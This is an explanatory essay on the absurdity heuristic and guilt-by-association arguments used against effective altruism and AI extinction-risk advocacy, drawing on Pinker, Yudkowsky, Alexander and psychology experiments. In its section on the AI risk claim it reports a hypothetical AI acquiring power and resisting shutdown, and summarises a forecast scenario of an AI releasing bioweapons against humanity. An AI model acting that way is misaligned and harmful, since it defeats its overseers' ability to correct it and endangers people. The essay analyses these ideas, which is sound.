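# The absurdity heuristic and attacks by association on effective altruism and AI risk advocacy

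## The two shortcuts and the movements they are used against

The absurdity heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person judges a claim improbable because it clashes with what normally happens. An association attack is an argument that discredits a claim or movement by linking it to disreputable people, groups or ideas. People use both on many subjects, and in recent years have often used them against the claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity (the AI risk claim) and against effective altruism, a movement that helped spread that claim.

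One paragraph by the psychologist Steven Pinker contains both shortcuts. It comes from a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania and appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a blog post whose author calls it harsh but close to his own view. Pinker criticizes the claim when he writes that people who fear an existential threat from AI pile one dubious assumption on another until they end up "way beyond the land of experience or plausibility". He also criticizes the people who hold it, writing that they share a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with parts of the effective altruist and rationalist communities, which in his telling went from preventing malaria to dreaming of a galaxy full of simulated minds. In conversation, people make the first complaint by saying "this sounds like science fiction" and the second by saying "look who believes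 it". Either complaint can be fair when the other is not, since sensible people sometimes believe far-fetched things and cranks are sometimes right.

In the same paragraph, Pinker also makes an argument that uses neither shortcut. He objects that every link in a chain of hypotheticals compounds the ignorance in the links before it. This is a good point about probability. If a forecast needs five assumptions, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the forecast has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A defender can answer by disputing the figures or by showing that several different chains lead to the same outcome. Most real dismissals mix shortcuts with arguments like this, and it would be unfair to treat Pinker's as mere prejudice.

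### Heuristics, priors and likelihood ratios

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives quick answers that are usually good enough, and a bias is the consistent error it produces in situations it does not fit. Absurdity bias is the error people make when they let the absurdity heuristic override better evidence or use it where it does not work.

Suppose a friend in Leeds phones to say that there is a kangaroo in her garden. Before the call, you might have put the chance of that at 1 in 10,000. This is the prior probability, the probability you give a claim before you consider a particular piece of evidence. The weight of the evidence, here the call, depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the call is if there is a kangaroo than if there is none. Say your friend would phone you half the time if there were a kangaroo, and on one day in 2,000 if there were none,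 either as a joke or because she had mistaken a large dog for one. The ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0005, which is 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of a kangaroo. That is still unlikely, but probable enough to justify a quick look if you are passing.

A sense of absurdity is in effect a quick estimate of the prior, while doubts about the speaker affect the likelihood ratio. If your friend is a known prankster, the ratio might fall to 20, and the chance that she really saw a kangaroo would be about 0.2% after her call. If she merely votes for a party you dislike, the ratio stays the same, unless that party's voters are more likely than other people to mistake a dog for a kangaroo. If a storm flattened the fence of a nearby wildlife park last night, the prior was higher than 1 in 10,000. Anyone who knew about the storm and still laughed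 and hung up was showing absurdity bias.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist community

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with the resources available. Levov (2026) reports in *Getting Good* that most of its members trace their ideas to a 1972 essay on famine by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that people in rich countries have a similar duty to the distant poor. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012, and the movement spread through universities, philanthropy and online groups. Its early causes included malaria and farm-animal welfare. Members choose causes by asking how many people a project helps, whether anyone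 else is already working on it, and whether it works when tested. Much of this work has nothing to do with AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a defense of the movement by a member, cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell of about 340,000 lives saved, mostly young children in poor countries.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. It is a thesis rather than a group with members, though many of its adherents are effective altruists. Some definitions of it are stronger than others. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes longtermists as believing that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group critical of the idea, defines longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate our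 decisions. Many people would accept the first definition and recoil from the second, so an opponent who uses the second makes the view look more absurd before giving any argument.

The rationalist community grew up around a handful of blogs, mainly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky had described the absurdity heuristic in a 2007 essay, and he also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Another central blog is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Astral Codex Ten*, formerly *Slate Star Codex*. Rationalists use probability theory and the psychology of bias to form true beliefs and act well on them. Many are also effective altruists, particularly around San Francisco, but a person can be a rationalist without giving to charity, or an effective altruist who works on bednets and has no opinion about superintelligence.

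### How the AI risk claim spread

Yudkowsky and his circle were early to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known academic case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most AI researchers paid little attention. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), one researcher with ten years in the field recalls knowing the arguments and assuming that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry. The researcher found that the reasons were mostly cultural and historical. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded, and researchers were too quick to dismiss outsiders who asked as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. This is one person's recollection, but it describes people in a technical profession using both shortcuts and relying on trust in respectable colleagues instead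 of an argument.

Meanwhile, the claim was reaching the people who build AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to the record of a long strategy discussion in October 2013 between Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who did not then work in technology and now runs the AI company Anthropic. Scribner recounts that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner also recounts that *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. The movement and the industry are therefore connected, but Olvera adds that AI safety has since built its own training programs, that many people now join out of concern about AI without any interest in EA, and that it is becoming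 a separate movement.

The clearest sign that the claim had spread beyond the community where it began came on May 30, 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors from Chinese universities. It also notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. The signatories include a member of Congress and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, so the list extends well beyond effective altruism.

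The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the sentence was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge means that each person knows this and knows that the others know it too, which is what someone needs before saying something odd-sounding at a meeting. The signatures are stronger evidence of who holds the belief than of whether it is true, since people can sign such a short sentence for many reasons and with very different probabilities in mind.

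By the autumn of 2026 some of the same people had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems among the serious risks and calls for models' capabilities to improve more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a risk of extinction "unacceptable", but when asked about a figure of 10% he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Ball reports with some dismay in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit,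 now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Experts are not unanimous. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and runs his own AI company, is not worried. Lajoie and Sridhar, AI researchers at Bengio's institute in Montreal, objected to the 2023 statement's focus on extinction. They began by observing that the rise of a superintelligent AI is a well-known Hollywood plotline.

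The attacks by association have changed as different people have taken up the claim. Ball complains that journalists hardly ask where the warnings come from, and argues that the AI industry imposed the whole story on the public. In September 2026, Trump administration officials blamed EA instead. Alexander answers the charge against the industry by saying that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 of them, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. But the surveys are open to the same kind of attack. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, the group that runs them, has taken EA money, and that some researchers suspect the movement influenced how the questions frame existential risk.

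A person can also reject EA and still worry about AI risk. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticizes EA for being close to the AI companies and open to handing the future to machines, and wants humanists to lead the opposition. Olvera takes nearly the opposite position, defending EA and regarding people who put the chance of human extinction above 50% as a loud minority who do not speak for most of AI safety. Both writers treat EA's standing and the size of the risk as separate matters, which is a difficulty for any argument that infers one directly from the other.

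### The claim itself

The argument for AI risk usually runs roughly as follows. Minds exist, so a thinking thing is at least possible. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against Bostrom's argument, lists this as the first premise. AI systems have grown more capable with each generation, and there is no strong reason to expect improvement to stop just below human level, so machines will eventually surpass people at most intellectual work. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their goals, and have no reliable way to ensure that a very capable system will pursue what they intended. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it has a reason to acquire power and resist shutdown. Competition pushes companies and states to deploy such systems before anyone has solved these problems. If a system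 can plan better than its makers, they might be unable to reverse the outcome.

That argument does not depend on longtermism, because a danger a decade away would threaten people who are alive now. The word "could" also matters, because those who accept the claim range from people who think disaster is nearly certain to people who think it is unlikely but worth a great deal of effort to prevent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that the risk is a fixed roll of the dice and argues that its size depends on how people build and govern the technology.

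Most readers, however, first meet a story. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander coauthored. In the passage, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and sends drones after the survivors. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, because it is one more thing that has to come true. The general claim requires only that one of many possible routes lead to disaster. A reader who finds the drones ridiculous has therefore not yet learned much about the general claim, whose probability Alexander himself has estimated at between one in five and one in three.

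Pinker also attacks the premises. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligent machines, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what observation and experiment reveal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that each GPT model has been more intelligent than the last in the plain sense of the word, and that his own case requires nothing more philosophical than this trend continuing. Evidence can bear on this disagreement, and neither man's argument here relies on how strange the conclusion sounds or who is associated with it.

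### Reductio ad absurdum

The absurdity heuristic is easy to confuse with *reductio ad absurdum*, a respectable form of argument in which one assumes a claim, derives a contradiction from it, and concludes that the claim is false. For example, to prove that there is no largest whole number, one assumes that there is one. Adding 1 to it gives a larger whole number, which contradicts the assumption. In a reductio, "absurd" describes the result derived from the claim, whereas someone using the absurdity heuristic applies the word to the claim itself without deriving anything.

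Outside mathematics, people use a looser version, in which the derived result is unacceptable rather than contradictory. Singer's essay argues that we ought to prevent very bad things whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Money can nearly always prevent something very bad, so comfortable people would have to give away far more than almost any of them do. Some readers conclude from this that the principle must be wrong. Singer recognized the consequence and wrote that acting on the principle would fundamentally change our lives and our world, but he kept the principle. The looser version therefore still depends on someone's judgment of what is too much to accept, but only at its last step, and anyone can check the earlier steps.

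A critic could argue against the AI risk claim that if superior intelligence brought control over others, the cleverest people would rule the world, and they plainly do not. A defender can answer that differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap between people and the AI the claim describes. Both sides can then examine the premise that superior intelligence brings control. A critic who says only that the claim "sounds like science fiction" reports a reaction and gives someone who does not share it no argument to answer.

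The second shortcut, attack by association, also resembles a reasonable practice, which is checking the record of the person making a claim. In September 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of having said, or helped others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) replies that he does find most of the doom scenarios preposterous, but that attacking an idea is not attacking a person. Duncan (2026), a software engineer who thinks cheap AI-powered hacking is a more serious danger than rogue superintelligence, instead defends scrutiny of the people in *Who Owns the Machines?*, under the heading "A reference check is not an ad hominem". Duncan has a point. Employers ask for references because a person's record predicts something about their work, and a forecaster's record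 can do the same for a forecast. Likewise, a sense that a claim is absurd often comes from long experience of how the world behaves. The question is when these shortcuts provide information about whether a claim is true and when people use them in place of that information.

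## How a claim comes to seem absurd

Suppose someone hears for the first time that a computer program might one day take control of the world from the people who wrote it. The listener compares this with what computer programs usually do, such as play music, ask for a password or recommend a film, and finds little resemblance. The mismatch immediately causes surprise or an urge to laugh, which the listener takes as a sign that the claim is improbable. This can happen before the speaker gives any reason for the claim.

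Whether a claim seems absurd depends heavily on which examples come to mind. An AI researcher thinks of different programs from someone who mostly uses spreadsheets, and may not find a surprising claim about AI absurd. The feeling of absurdity reflects only how much the claim differs from the listener's examples. To judge from this feeling how probable the claim is, the listener has to assume that those examples are a fair sample of what can happen.

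### Yudkowsky's account

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) began with the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge how probable something is from how closely it resembles a typical case. For example, people tend to guess that a shy, tidy man is a librarian, even though there are far more salesmen than librarians. Yudkowsky suggested that the absurdity heuristic is, at first glance, the reverse: the less an event resembles what a process typically produces, the less likely the process seems to produce it. His examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life, and machines thinking, which seems less absurd now than it did in 2007.

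Yudkowsky also guessed that the mind might have separate machinery for detecting absurdity, and that people react more strongly when an absurdity would wreck a plan or suggests that someone is cheating. If a friend says she saw a little blue man in the street yesterday, you may just raise an eyebrow. You will object much harder if she says that he will catch her when she jumps off a cliff, or that he will bring you a pot of gold once you hand over your wallet. Yudkowsky thought this second guess might explain why people so violently dismiss forecasts of future technology as absurd. His essay offers no evidence for it, but it makes sense, since believing a false promise can do more harm than believing a false anecdote. People who warn about AI often ask for donations or new laws, so their claims are closer to the promise of gold than to the story about the street.

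Yudkowsky accepted that the absurdity heuristic is usually right, because most objects do not fall upward. But helium balloons do, and he wanted to know when such exceptions are predictable. He named three conditions under which the heuristic becomes a bias.

The first is that someone knows the underlying laws, which ought to override an impression based on surface appearance. A liter of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a liter of helium less than 0.2, so each liter of helium can lift about a gram. A party balloon holding 14 liters of helium can therefore lift its own 3 grams of rubber. Anyone who can do this arithmetic should expect the balloon to rise, although Yudkowsky suspected that many people would not quite believe it until they saw it happen.

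His historical example is the inventor Lee de Forest, whom US prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in his Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years, and the prosecutors called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". But Guglielmo Marconi had already sent a telegraph signal across the Atlantic in 1901, so no known law of physics ruled it out, and in 1915 engineers transmitted speech from Virginia to Paris. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his business associates, so the prosecutors had good reason to suspect the company even though they were wrong about radio.

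The second condition is a more general version of the first. Someone ignores abstract evidence, such as a set of studies, because its conclusion clashes with a familiar rule. Yudkowsky's example was research finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health. Some people reject this finding simply because medicine cures the sick. He counted that as absurdity bias, but a person who rejects it after finding a flaw in the research methods is not showing the bias.

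The third condition is that the surface rules change over the period in question. Yudkowsky argued that this is normal in forecasting, because the rules of everyday life are unstable over fifty years, and he claimed that over the last few centuries the heuristic had done worse than admitting ignorance. He did not conclude that anything can happen, since as far as anyone knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

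Another commenter asked the harder question of which features of the world are stable, and for how long. The essay offers no way to answer this, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on the answer. "Machines do what their owners want" might be a lasting regularity, or it might only describe the machines people have built so far. Giving up judgments of absurdity would not help either, if Alexander is right that every argument eventually rests on one.

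A third commenter noticed that "absurd" can mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is extremely low, perhaps under 1 in 100. A lack of surface plausibility may well be some evidence against a claim, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that the claim is false, particularly when the claim is about the distant future.

### Judging by resemblance

The best-supported part of this account is that people judge probability by resemblance. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 88 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. The undergraduates then ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "Linda is a bank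 teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The second statement must be at least as probable as the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The Linda experiment tests the absurdity heuristic almost as directly as it tests representativeness. Linda's description clashes with the idea that she is a bank teller, so students rate it as unlikely. Adding that she is a feminist reduces the clash, and students raise their estimate, even though an added detail can only lower the true probability or leave it unchanged.

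The error also appears when money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of about 0.8% and the longer one about 0.5%. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer one, which looks more typical of the die because it has a higher proportion of green.

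Researchers have reproduced this error, called the conjunction fallacy, many times, though Yudkowsky's chapter slightly overstates the evidence when it reports that the error has survived every experiment designed to explain it away. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a leading critic of this research, has stressed that far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Experts also make it. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story sound more natural.

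Extra detail can also have the opposite effect. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probabilities of the separate pathways that could lead to it. Each pathway is less probable than the outcome as a whole, and seeing the smaller numbers seems to lower people's overall estimate. Someone who lists ten routes to an AI disaster, each with a 1% chance, may therefore leave an audience less worried than before, even though the combined chance is almost 10% if the routes are independent.

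### What is hard to imagine

A sense of absurdity can come from difficulty of recall as well as from resemblance. People judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. For instance, more English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because words are easier to search for by their first letter. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested the heuristic in experiments with 877 people and found that ease of recall generally tracked real frequency, but that relying on it produced consistent errors.

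One such error concerns events that have never happened. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, which described them as "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst flood they could remember as roughly the worst that could occur. He suggests that people tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody remembers one.

If this is correct, helping people imagine an event should make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested this before the 1976 US presidential election. Among 97 undergraduates, those asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than did those asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them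 more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave the same answers as those who only pictured it.

The opposite case, where people try to imagine something and fail, is closer to absurdity. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2002), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others were given hard ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely. Depalma repeated the design in *Increasing Perceptions of Disease Vulnerability Through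 Imagery* (1996), and imagining the symptoms again changed how vulnerable students felt to an invented disease. For AIDS, men felt more vulnerable after imagining the symptoms than after reading about them, whereas reading raised women's sense of vulnerability.

Repeatedly imagining an event may also make it seem more plausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine meetings with people they knew, built from random combinations of a person, a place and an object. The students pictured some meetings once and others four times, then rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5. Imagining a meeting four times raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant meetings and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones, but made no reliable difference for neutral ones. The emotional meetings had at first seemed less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition removed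 that difference.

Larger and more recent experiments on dramatic risks give less support to the idea that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, asked some of their 277 participants to imagine sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire. These people rated the risk of terror attacks no higher than people who had thought about terrorism in general terms or had done no exercise. In *I Can See Clearly Now* (Bø and Wolff, 2020), 170 students imagined floods or the effects of extreme temperatures, again with no effect. The researchers had registered both designs in advance, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction. However, the climate experiment is a weak test of judged probability, because participants rated how risky floods would be *if* they experienced more of them. In a pilot survey for the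 same project, about 750 tourists in Bergen rated how easily they could imagine an effect of climate change and how likely it was. The correlation was 0.44, but people may find it easier to picture what they already expect. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes studies from 2021 that did find an effect, including one in which imagining a personalized scenario raised the perceived risk of spreading Covid among older adults.

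*The availability heuristic revisited*, an experiment with only 28 undergraduates, led some of them to believe that an irrelevant feature of the situation was helping them recall examples, and others that it was hindering them. Those who thought they were getting help gave the lowest estimates of frequency, and those who thought they were being hindered gave the highest. The students were using the feeling of ease as evidence of frequency, and discounted it when they thought it had another cause.

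How easily people process a statement also affects whether they believe it. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements that were repeated each time, but not for new ones. Many laboratories have since reproduced this result. The usual explanation is that people process familiar statements with less effort and mistake that ease for truth. A strange claim lacks this advantage when people first hear it, so it should seem less strange with repetition, whether or not it is true.

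### Treating the improbable as impossible

The clearest evidence that people reject things merely for being unusual comes from children. In *Improbable or impossible?*, Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. Like the adults, the children said that nobody could walk through a wall, but they also often said that nobody could keep a lion as a pet or make a building shaped like a coffee mug. Four-year-olds denied such improbable events almost as often as impossible ones, six-year-olds denied them about half the time, and even eight-year-olds accepted them less often than adults did. Shtulman and Carey argued that children mistake their failure to imagine circumstances in which an event would occur for evidence that no such circumstances exist.

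Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, list about a dozen studies that replicate or extend this finding, in Western countries and elsewhere. They also tested whether children hear "could someone have a pet peacock?" as a question about whether anyone should. They split 159 four- to seven-year-olds into two groups and asked one whether such things could happen and the other whether they had ever happened. Both groups mostly answered no to the improbable events, which suggests that children who said these events could not happen meant it literally.

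Even so, children do not treat improbable and impossible events exactly alike. Pabla and colleagues note that children take longer to judge improbable events, and that at ages 6 to 8 they have trouble picturing impossible events but not improbable ones. This counts against the theory that children deny whatever they cannot imagine. A competing theory is that they judge an event by searching their memory for something similar. Goulding and Friedman, in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either an ordinary fact or an improbable one, then asked about a related improbable event. Children were more willing to accept the event when it resembled one they already knew about. Explaining how an event could happen can also help, but neither method persuades children every time.

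People mostly grow out of this by adulthood, so these studies are limited evidence about adults who dismiss AI risk. Under time pressure, adults sometimes say that an immoral act is impossible, though they would normally accept that it can happen. This hints that the early tendency survives, but immoral acts are a special case, because "you can't do that" often means "you shouldn't do that."

Surprise can also make people more curious. WHQR (2024) reports experiments in which toddlers were better at remembering a toy's name after seeing it appear in a seemingly impossible way. Shtulman, who was not involved in the work, said that surprise makes children pay closer attention, but that they are worse at telling the improbable from the impossible without physical evidence in front of them. A warning about future AI lacks such evidence, as does a verbal description of a helium balloon, because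 the listener cannot yet watch what is being described.

None of these experiments isolates a separate absurdity detector of the kind Yudkowsky proposed, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Resemblance, memory and ease of imagining may be enough to produce the whole effect. To show otherwise, an experimenter would need pairs of claims that people find equally atypical and equally hard to picture, but in which they still reject one claim more firmly as absurd. The guess about cheating would be easier to test by putting the little blue man in an anecdote for some participants and in a request for money for others, then comparing how strongly they object.

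### Science fiction

Films make claims about AI risk both easier to picture and easier to mock. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily imagine machines turning on humanity, and people tend to judge what they can easily imagine as more probable. Yudkowsky complained that reporters writing about AI know the film is fiction but cite it like something that has happened once and might happen again. He called this the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence. It may be hard to resist, since even ridiculous suggestions affect people's estimates. In one experiment he describes, people first considered whether Einstein had visited the United States before or after the year 1215, and this pulled their guesses about the real date as strongly as a sensible year did.

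The same picture can make people laugh. Someone who has met killer robots only in films will naturally compare a warning about AI with other film plots, which rarely come true. This is again a judgment by resemblance, but to stories rather than to things computers do. It helps explain the appeal of Lajoie and Sridhar's opening remark about Hollywood. The film also adds metal skeletons and time travel, but the AI risk claim doesn't depend on these or on the drones in *AI 2027*.

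A film about murderous machines should barely change a viewer's estimate of the danger in either direction. Screenwriters choose plots for their drama and would have written about such machines whether or not they were a real danger, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A commenter on Hanson's *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, the blog post that prompted Yudkowsky's essay, gave the general rule that an easily imagined scenario deserves no more confidence than the sources that feed the imagination. The commenter added that failing to imagine something shows only that a mental search failed. People seem able to follow this advice sometimes, judging by the students who discounted their ease of recall once they had another explanation for it.

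Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his chapter, using the example of an asteroid. If a novel described an asteroid strike destroying civilization, a critic could call the book extreme, dystopian and apocalyptic. That might be good literary criticism, but estimating the annual probability of a strike would require studying astronomy and the historical record. He also suspected that the phrase "end of the world" makes people think as they do about myths and films, so that they calmly discuss everyone's death even though they would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris. He admitted that this was only his own observation.

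Yudkowsky also warned his readers against using such ideas to dismiss their opponents. In a study he cites, politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning about gun control and affirmative action, because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked. A believer in AI risk could similarly avoid listening to skeptics by attributing all their doubts to absurdity bias, though the skeptics may still be right about AI.

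### Frightening and unfamiliar risks

Research on how people perceive danger contains the strongest evidence against the idea that strangeness makes people dismiss a risk. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarizes much of it. When Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Laypeople's ratings most closely followed dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, deadly and beyond one's control. Nuclear power scored high on dread and on a second factor, unfamiliarity, which measured how new, invisible and poorly understood a hazard seemed. An out-of-control AI would presumably score high on both, so Slovic's results suggest that people would fear it more than an expert would, rather than dismiss it.

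This may be compatible with the absurdity heuristic, because "risky" does not mean "probable". Bø and Wolff cite evidence that people judge risk almost entirely by how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore its probability. A person can think a reactor meltdown very unlikely and still rank nuclear power as the greatest risk. Slovic's participants also knew that reactors existed and that accidents happened. A sense of absurdity may operate earlier, when people decide whether something can happen at all, and dread may take over once they accept that it can. This would explain how a person could go quickly from mocking AI risk to being terrified of it, but nobody has tested this conjecture directly.

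General feelings about a technology also affect how risky it seems. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people who learned that a technology was more beneficial than they had thought also came to see it as less risky, though they had learned nothing new about its risks. Time pressure strengthened the link between the two judgments. He recognized the pattern in himself. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After working through the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits, but AI had become one of his greatest worries.

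Critics of AI risk advocacy can draw on a related theory from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, in which Kuran and Sunstein argue that a risk can come to seem more and more plausible simply because people keep talking about it. Some people infer from others' worry that the risk is real, and some play along to protect their reputations. Activists can start such a cascade on purpose, with good or bad results for society. A skeptic can fairly ask how much of the growing concern about AI has spread in this way. But where worrying about AI makes people look foolish, those who worry keep quiet to protect their reputations, and their silence makes the worry look more foolish still. The Center for AI Safety hoped its one-sentence statement would help end that silence.

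## When a sense of absurdity is good evidence

Scott Alexander made fun of Neom, a planned Saudi city with a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. His main argument against it was that it was absurd. A reader expressed concern, and Alexander saw the problem, since he believes several things many people find absurd, including that AI is dangerous. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022), he answered that nobody can do without the absurdity heuristic, because every argument eventually relies on it.

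### Where arguments stop

Suppose Alexander had carefully calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. He would be assuming that Saudi builders cannot work ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could test that by studying Saudi construction projects and adding up every possible saving, but he would still be assuming that no Saudi conspiracy has secretly invented an amazing building method. His only reason to rule that out is that it would be absurd, and any better reason would have undefended premises of its own. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but someone who questioned all of them would never reach a conclusion, so outside a formal system with official axioms, everyone has to stop somewhere and trust their own judgment.

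A writer doesn't need to argue for a premise that readers already accept, and Alexander expected his readers to find Neom absurd right away. He objected to people who claim to settle a live dispute and then resort to ridicule. When he was young, a friend recommended a book full of bad studies in favor of extrasensory perception. He looked for rebuttals and found only jeering, which didn't explain what was wrong with the studies.

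The regress shows that people cannot avoid judgments of absurdity, not that those judgments are accurate. Someone who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans has also stopped at a premise that seems too obvious to defend. A judgment of absurdity is better evidence when its premise sums up more relevant experience. "Nobody builds ten times more cheaply than everyone else" is therefore a much safer premise than "Machines do not take control from their makers." The first draws on a vast number of buildings, and any company that could build that cheaply would quickly take over the market. The second draws on a vast number of machines, but until recently none of them could make a plan.

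Alexander accepted Yudkowsky's three conditions for absurdity bias, but thought they mainly help when somebody else has already supplied the contrary facts. For a person thinking alone, he offered some partial remedies. The first was calibration training, in which you write down predictions with probabilities and see how they turn out. If a third of the things you gave a 1% chance happen, you are dismissing things too early. He also suggested looking again when someone you trust asks you to and brings you the facts, although he had just called relying on other people a coward's way out. His other suggestion was to occasionally fact-check something you are completely sure of, since if everybody did this, someone would eventually catch the mistakes. Calibration training is probably the least useful of these for AI risk, because a record of election forecasts can show that you are generally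 overconfident, but nobody has a record of forecasts about superintelligence.

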